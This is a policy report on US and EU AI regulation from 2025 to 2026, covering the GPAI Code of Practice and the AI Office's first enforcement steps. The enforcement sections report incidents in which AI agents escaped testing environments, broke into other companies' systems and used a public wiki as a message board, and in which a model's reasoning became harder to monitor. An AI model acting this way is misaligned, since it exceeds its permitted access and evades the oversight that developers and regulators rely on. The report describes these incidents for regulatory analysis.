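The federal government may still override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws and to draw up a list of "onerous" ones by March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* lists California's laws among the likely targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need Congress or the courts. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

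### The federal "voluntary framework" of 2026

The same administration that opposed state regulation then took a close interest in individual models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities on a large scale. On 2 June the president signed an executive order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. It works in three steps:

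1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

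The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence. Mandatory licensing had been a concern from the beginning. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in June that an earlier draft had an access period of 90 days and that some critics feared a voluntary review could become licensing.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. The company was able to restore them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying it did so at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release around 8 July.

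In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will treat a request as an order. Conner had made the same case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration.

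Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good reason to doubt that the executive order itself could compel anyone. But the administration used a separate power, export controls, against Anthropic, and the models were offline for almost three weeks.

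"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of June and July 2026, because the government decided when the public could use two companies' leading models. Two cases are not enough to show that every later release works the same way, and the document that might show whether it does is secret.

The administration completed the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government told the group it would withhold all 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House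 Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

The 2023 pledges were public, but no official had the job of checking whether companies kept them. Under the 2026 framework, officials can examine a model before release, and the government has shown it can take a model off the market. But the terms each company agrees to are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept them or whether the government applied the same rules to its competitors.

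## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: drafting, content and legal effect

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), published on 10 July 2025, has a regulator to monitor it, unlike the White House and Seoul pledges. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The GPAI Code was also backed by law almost from the start, because the AI Act's duties for these providers began to apply three weeks after it was published, whereas the first platform codes ran for years before the DSA.

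### The duties behind the code

Article 53 of the AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which is a model that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
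- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that systemic risk in the AI Act means a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because it could harm health, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, by the experts who drafted the safety part of the GPAI Code, gives OpenAI's o3 as a 2025 example of such a model.

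These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act are general, and codes of practice are supposed to supply the detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes that cover at least these duties. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had proposed such codes in their own versions of the law. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for general-purpose models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Negotiators added the codes in the final, closed talks on the law. The codes are meant to serve until European standards exist, but the Commission has not even requested a standard for general-purpose models.

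### What signing is worth

A signatory can use the GPAI Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. But the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states at the outset that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could keep every commitment and still be in breach of the law.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes most of the practical differences between signing the code and not signing it. The rule on fines comes from the AI Act.

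| | Company that signs | Company that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the GPAI Code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain |
| What the AI Office concentrates on | Whether the company keeps its commitments | The company's own measures, probably with more requests for information and for access to models |
| Fines | The Commission may take kept commitments into account and lower a fine | No reduction on this ground |
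| Changing its mind | It may withdraw at any time | It may sign at any time |

The AI Act requires every provider that does not sign the GPAI Code to show that it complies in another way. The Commission suggests that a provider could do this with a "gap analysis", which compares its own measures with the Code's. A company that refuses to sign may therefore have to work through the Code anyway. This requirement puts more pressure on it than the DSA puts on platforms that refuse a code.

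Signatories also received an informal one-year grace period, according to Gil Gasiola, in which the AI Office would treat those that had not yet fully implemented the GPAI Code as acting in good faith. In its FAQ, the Commission promises only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. The period ended in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

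Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" in the EU. The AI Act did not explain what this meant. On one reading, the code would have become the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that simplifies parts of the AI Act, removed this power. According to its recitals, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance. A published assessment that the code is adequate is now enough. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already published theirs on 1 August 2025.

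The Commission can still impose common rules for Articles 53 and 55 on the whole industry if it finds a code inadequate, but it has lost its clearest means of extending an adequate code to companies that refuse to sign it. The power to impose common rules gave companies a reason to help produce an acceptable text in 2025, but it gives an individual company little reason to sign now that the Commission has accepted that text.

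### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office had 13 independent experts draft the GPAI Code, whereas the signatories of the disinformation codes wrote those texts themselves. The experts chaired four working groups without pay. The chairs for systemic risk included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most of the 13 had a background in computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU.

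Almost 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and according to Gil Gasiola, more than 1,400 stakeholders took part over the whole process. The chairs did not need a consensus and adopted some rules that many participants rejected. But they had to produce a code that companies would sign and the Commission would find adequate, which gave the companies and the Commission a good deal of influence over the result.

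Providers of GPAI models had their own workshops with the chairs. Everyone else could send written comments, ask for a separate meeting, or attend four plenary sessions where few people had the chance to speak. There is some basis for this arrangement in Article 56, which provides for model providers to "participate" in the drafting and for others to "support" it.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, only nine months after the law entered into force, and the chairs missed it by more than two months.

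| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages, with measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with commitments, measures and key performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them on systemic risk |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, with ten commitments in the one on systemic risk |

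The Commission has since published a separate voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes it as a set of practical steps for meeting the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act.

### The indicators that disappeared

The second draft contained key performance indicators, which would have been the GPAI Code's equivalent of the reporting indicators in the 2022 disinformation code, but none of the ten commitments in the final safety chapter has one. The chairs had warned in their introduction to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that any part of the text might still change. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the text, and they described their work on the content as refining "Commitments and Measures"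 (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Leaving the indicators out was lawful because Article 56 says that the AI Office and the AI Board must aim for codes that include them "as appropriate", which allows the two bodies to decide that none are appropriate. Why the indicators were dropped is harder to establish, because the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

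The omission is defensible. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how safe a model is, and testing methods change quickly, so an indicator from 2025 might have been useless by 2026. A poor indicator can also mislead people for years, as the removal rate did under the hate speech code.

But the safety chapter now has almost nothing that would let outsiders compare companies. Most of the remaining numbers are deadlines and quantities of paperwork, such as the number of days for reporting an incident or of test samples in a report. Even if every signatory met all of them, the AI Office might still not know which company's models were the most dangerous. It will receive a great deal of evidence about each model, probably much more than the Commission ever had about a platform, but each company will choose what form that evidence takes.

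### Objections from industry and civil society

European companies objected mainly to the timing and the burden. In early July 2025, chief executives of leading companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act and the GPAI Code, according to *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House. The French AI developer Mistral was among the companies that wanted a delay (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). The Commission declined the request, and Mistral signed the code.

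Google signed too, but its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the GPAI Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Civil society groups had almost the opposite complaints. Some accused the AI Office and the chairs of giving American technology companies privileged access. Others approved of the open process but found it too fast and too technical to follow. Critics also wanted companies to tell the public more about their models, and said the drafts had weakened protections for fundamental rights.

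The companies did have better access, as the separate workshops show. They know the technology best and are the only ones that have to comply, which is the usual defence of this access. But the same was true of the platforms in 2018, and their code had no measurable objectives. Independent chairs were a real safeguard that the earlier process lacked, but the confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from tracing a change in the text to a company's request or showing that there was no such request.

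The final text partly supports the complaint about fundamental rights. Gil Gasiola lists four risks that every provider covered by the safety chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and loss of privacy are not on the list. Providers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make that judgement themselves.

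### One model, from framework to incident report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model and worries most that criminals will use it for cyberattacks. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, the signatory goes through seven steps.

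1. **Framework.** The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, the GPAI Code's version of a frontier safety framework. It describes when the company will test its models, what levels of risk it distinguishes, what protection each level needs, and when it expects to reach the next level. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
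2. **Risk identification.** The company takes the four compulsory risks, adds any other systemic risks it finds, and writes scenarios for each. One scenario might be a criminal group that uses the model to break into hospital networks.
3. **Evaluation.** It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities, or just a word such as "moderate". Outside evaluators normally take part, and a company that uses none must explain to the AI Office which exception applies.
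4. **Acceptance decision.** The company compares the results with its own criteria and adds a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.
5. **Mitigation.** If the risk is too high, the company adds protections and repeats steps 2 to 4. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users send, or limit access to customers it has vetted. It must also protect the model from theft.
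6. **Report to the AI Office.** By the day of release, the company submits a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but a shorter one must come first.
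7. **Monitoring and incident reporting.** After release, the company gives outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

The company must update the Model Report when the reasoning in it no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must in most cases update the report at least every six months. A company can rely on a comparison with an earlier model if the new one is similarly safe or safer, and smaller companies can give less detail.

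The company never needs the AI Office's permission. It can release the model on the day it submits the report, before anyone at the AI Office has read it. The deadline would have settled part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card, because the regulator would have been due a report by the model's release. The public, however, receives a summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

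### The thresholds that companies set themselves

The fourth step determines whether a company may release a model, and the company chooses the threshold. Suppose two signatories each have a model that completes 45% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Company A considers the risk unacceptable at 60% and subtracts a safety margin of ten points, so its limit is 50% and it can release the model. Company B considers the risk unacceptable at 50% and uses the same margin, so its limit is 40% and it has to add protections first. Both companies have followed the GPAI Code if they can justify their choices.

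Companies have similar freedom at several other points.

| What the company sets | What limits its choice |
|---|---|
| Risk tiers, and how it uses them to decide what is acceptable | Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not have reached at least one of them |
| The size of the safety margin | It must be "appropriate" and allow for weak tests and failing safeguards |
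| When to run lighter tests during development | The company must explain its trigger points in the framework |
| Which attackers its security should withstand | They must include insiders and outside groups other than states |

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the GPAI Code requires a company to justify its criteria to the AI Office. The AI Office could tell Company A that its 60% threshold is too high. Following the GPAI Code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the Commission could also find that Company A had failed to reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires. But the Commission would have to defend a threshold of its own, and neither the GPAI Code nor Article 55 contains one.

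The chapter uses the word "appropriate" throughout, and its glossary lets companies meet that standard by following best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. If most of these providers became less careful, the standard could fall too. Griffin saw the same danger in the platform codes. The danger is limited here because a method must still be suitable for reducing the risk, and several measures, including those on evaluation, require at least the state of the art.

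The GPAI Code also allows companies to rewrite their frameworks, as several have done. A signatory must record how and why it changed the text and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Code's rule against proceeding when a risk is unacceptable has no exception for competition, although OpenAI's own framework does. However, a company that writes its own criteria could try to include competitors' behavior in them.

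The code commits signatories to protecting their models against theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is sensible because thieves gain little from stealing a model weaker than one they can get for free. However, the exemption covers more models each time a developer publishes a stronger open model, so one company's release can lower the security requirements for another's model.

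The commitment on internal responsibility is more concrete than most. A company can presume that it has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees systemic risk and an executive who does not run research or products monitors it. Even so, after companies had worked with the code for 15 months, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) finds that this measure needs clarification more than any other part of the commitment, and provides a detailed checklist.

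### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole text. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral from Europe. xAI signed one chapter. The AI Office chairs a task force of signatories, much like the one under the disinformation code.

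An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names besides xAI. Eight small organisations no longer appear on it and one has been added, but the Commission does not explain the changes. Companies can withdraw at any time, though some of the eight may never have been providers of general-purpose models. Their absence makes little difference because the largest developers that signed are all still listed.

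Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). The second objection is partly fair. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate their models, but the code's safety chapter also expects them to give outsiders free access after release and not to retaliate against those who publish their findings. Gil Gasiola calls the provision on external evaluators controversial.

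A voluntary code can go further than the law because a company that dislikes the extra measures can decline to sign. Meta's objection to them still has some merit, since the Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed the GPAI Code compare themselves with it, which makes the extra measures a benchmark for everyone. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because without the GPAI Code it has only the general wording of Articles 53 and 55 to work from, which is even less certain.

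Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, are also missing from the list. They have the same duties under the AI Act as any other company that offers such models in the EU.

A company can sign the GPAI Code without having published a safety framework. As of mid-2026, for example, Mistral had still not published the one it promised at Seoul. This does not necessarily breach the Code, because Mistral may have no model with systemic risk, or may have given the AI Office a framework that it was not obliged to publish.

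xAI's public framework does not tie release decisions to its thresholds, although the only chapter that xAI signed requires this. Either the company has given the AI Office something more complete than its public framework, or it is not doing what it promised. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the AI Office can.

### One code or three

On 31 July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign only the GPAI Code's Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, set out how to meet Article 53 of the AI Act. xAI said that it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and the copyright rules were overreach (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

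The AI Act does not clearly allow a company to sign only the safety chapter. Article 56 lets providers whose models pose no systemic risk limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, and so skip that chapter, but it has no provision for signing that chapter alone. Two weeks before xAI's announcement, Gil Gasiola had called it unclear whether the Commission would accept selective signatures. He wrote that requiring companies to sign the full text would avoid fragmentation, but would conflict with the code's voluntary nature and might deter them from signing.

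The Commission accepted xAI's signature, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Because xAI could sign the safety chapter alone, a legal scholar who co-chaired the drafting of the copyright rules concludes that there are in effect three codes. The working groups had drifted apart during the drafting, and the AI Office never appointed the overall coordinator it had planned. The Commission published the result as three "separately authored" chapters, and its guidelines state that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter's duties only. Other companies should therefore be able to sign only the transparency chapter or only the copyright chapter.

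Some evidence counts against the co-chair's conclusion. The Commission calls the text a single code, each chapter uses the same name for the whole, and the form that companies sign commits them to "the Code of Practice". Article 56 also suggests that a company with a high-risk model should accept the whole code or none of it, because the article would hardly need a special rule for simpler models if every company could choose. The conclusion still correctly describes what the Commission does, and a court is unlikely to overturn the practice, because companies benefit from having the choice and so have little reason to sue.

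Companies that choose which chapters to sign have less freedom than the platforms had when they dropped individual measures from the disinformation code. Their choices are also much easier to see, since the Commission explains xAI's in one sentence on its list of signatories.

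## The first months of enforcement behind the AI code

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage informally with providers of general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has been able to compel them, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has used its new powers only to demand information.

### A year of cooperation

The Commission said the AI Office would work closely with providers for a year from August 2025, "in particular" those adhering to the GPAI Code, according to a text that EUbusiness republished. Signatories also had their task force and the AI Office's promise to be lenient if they had only partially implemented the code.

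Most of the work took place in "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a company discuss how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they were meant to improve companies' practices, but it does not name any company involved or any practice that changed. Outsiders therefore know less about the dialogues than they knew about the 2018 disinformation code, whose signatories published reports, although the reports were poor.

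The dialogues did produce some early warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents days later. According to Euronext, EU officials said both companies had informed the Commission before the news became public.

Access to models was harder to obtain. Before August, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Mythos, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests the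 new powers helped, although Anthropic may also have wanted to repair relations with Brussels.

Companies did worse on the duty that outsiders can check most easily, publishing a summary of training content. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many had provided only sketchy information and some had provided none. The law already required the summary for new models, but the year of cooperation did not get every company to publish even this fairly simple document.

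### What the Commission can do now

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models run from asking questions to taking a model off the market and imposing fines.

1. **Request information (Article 91).** If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for not answering. False, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. The Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).
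2. **Evaluate a model (Article 92).** The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can require a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. A structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (also Article 93).** The Commission can limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market altogether.
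5. **Impose fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company first receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, half the maximum under the DSA. Losing access to the EU market could easily cost more. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, about eight weeks without EU sales would reduce its revenue by €600 million.

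The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of model evaluations. The Commission can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do. A company that could watch the tests might learn what the Commission was looking for and train its next model to pass.

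The same regulation lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Companies do not need permission to release a model in the EU, so interim measures are the fastest way to stop a dangerous release.

Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this exception matters less with each new release. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, for example, came out in 2026 and have no grace period.

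### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the requests contained.

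| Subject | Who received questions | What the AI Office asked |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and training data | More than 30 companies, chosen because they had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions | How they comply with EU copyright rules |
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | How they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor use after release |

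Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, confirms that providers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He infers that the AI Office expects every provider by now to have classified its models, prepared its documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the GPAI Code or found another way to comply. His firm benefits if companies believe they need help with this, but the questions Virkkunen described were indeed fairly detailed.

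Before enforcement began, the Commission had suggested that companies outside the GPAI Code would probably receive more requests than signatories. The first round of requests does not clearly confirm this. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, and the copyright questions went to companies that had ignored earlier questions. The AI Office apparently chose recipients based on how they had behaved rather than whether they had signed.

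Signing probably still helped, because the AI Office had promised to work most closely with signatories, and companies in close dialogue with it were less likely to receive a request. Even if all 22 companies on the GPAI Code's list had received a request, at least nine recipients would be non-signatories. But Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot compare how often the office questioned signatories and non-signatories.

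### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Despite close dialogue, the two best-known signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, soon faced formal inquiries from the Commission. The inquiries arose from two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

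In September another case raised doubts about how quickly companies report incidents. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites an article in The Next Web reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the public confirmation. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so without knowing when it filed the report.

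On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents before.

Both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents about the summer incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests in October, but she said that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If the report is right, the AI Office moved from dialogue to formal demands within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, which is good evidence that it does not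 intend to rely on dialogue alone.

The investigation also raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

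Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. Recital 97 gives this view some support. It exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to help build its commercial ones could fail the first condition, and a break-in that exposed personal data would raise doubts about the second.

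The opposing argument is at least as strong for a model the company was only testing, because the research exclusion has no exception for accidents. The Commission can avoid part of this problem by asking about the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, since the companies probably contain and monitor those in similar ways. But to fine OpenAI for the break-in itself, it would probably have to win this argument in court.

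In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Companies already had to report serious incidents, so the first question suggests that either some reports were missing or the Commission suspected that other incidents had fallen below the reporting threshold.

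The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and developers read it to detect plans they would want to stop. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that detecting such plans this way had become harder and less reliable. The company released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning that the model's goals match what its developers intend. OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

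OpenAI's choice is risky because monitoring is one of the main ways to find out whether a model is aligned. If developers can read less of a model's reasoning, they have less evidence that its goals can be trusted. The AI Office can ask OpenAI to justify the decision, but neither the AI Act nor the GPAI Code specifies how much monitorability is enough.

### Staff, experts and whistleblowers

The AI Office needs staff who understand the models to check the companies' answers. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is relevant to the incidents of 2026.

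The total overstates how many people can work on enforcement. The European Commission lists six units in the AI Office, including units for robotics, innovation and health. A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act wrote in European Business Review that two of the units should have over 200 staff between them, which is more than the whole office has now.

The office is now recruiting 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers. Forkast puts the new total at about 165, apparently by adding them to an older count of 125. Adding them to Virkkunen's figure gives about 180. Both totals cover the whole office.

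Hiring is slow partly because few European AI experts have the right skills. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of Interface says that experts in demand often move to the United States for higher pay, or to European cities with more AI companies than Brussels. A larger budget would help the office offer higher pay, but it could not quickly increase the number of qualified candidates.

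The Commission therefore also relies on outside experts. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office an alert about a model. An alert can lead to information requests, evaluations or a Commission decision to designate the model as one with systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

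On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, monitorability and AI systems that improve themselves, concerns that also prompted several of the November questions. The European Commission notes that most of the panel's members work in academia. They can tell the AI Office which risks to investigate, but they advise part-time and cannot replace staff who run tests every day.

The AI Office has asked outside contractors to bid for the testing work, and one part of the contract covers AI agents. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the company being tested in the previous 12 months. That is a sensible protection, but it could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because AI companies are among their main clients.

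Those existing contracts already limit what evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. An expert appointed by the Commission reports to the Commission, so a company could not decide which findings the regulator sees. The public might still see very little, because the Commission must also protect business secrets.

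Employees can tell the AI Office things that no test would show, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. The office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, a complaints tool, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to keep reports through all three confidential. According to PPC Land, two of the three require a name, and the AI Office keeps case files for ten years after closing them. The whistleblower tool is presumably the one that allows anonymity, since employees risk the most by identifying themselves.

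### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

In November 2026 several organisations asked the EU's heads of government to ensure full enforcement of the rules on frontier AI. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, wrote the open letter together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk describes it, the letter contains two main demands about enforcement:

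- the Commission should follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market;
- the EU should develop the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves, for example about their use of computing power and their test results.

The Commission says that in one important way "nothing changes in August", because the AI Office will continue the dialogues and, if anything, intensify them. The Commission may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough, but it wants to decide case by case, whereas the letter's supporters want it to commit to going further now.

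The Commission has a reasonable case for starting with dialogue. Both companies told it about the summer's incidents before the public knew, and they might be less open if every disclosure led to proceedings. Formal cases are also slow. Under the DSA, the Commission took almost two years to get from opening proceedings against X to its first fine, and an AI company would probably replace the model in question in that time.

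The need to act quickly is also an argument against long dialogues. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, told The Next Web, "We got lucky this time." The duties had applied for a year by then, but the AI Office did not yet have the power to enforce them. It is still too early to call the Office slow, since its powers are four months old and it sent its first requests within three weeks.

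The demand for verification is better justified than the demand for immediate escalation. An information request produces another self-declaration, and the threat of a fine for false answers works only if the Commission can discover that an answer is false.

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. A company that used $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations but declared $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ could avoid that presumption. It would then also avoid the additional duties in Article 55, unless the Commission designated the model for other reasons. The Commission cannot repeat the training to check the figure, so it would need the company's records, evidence about its hardware or help from an employee.

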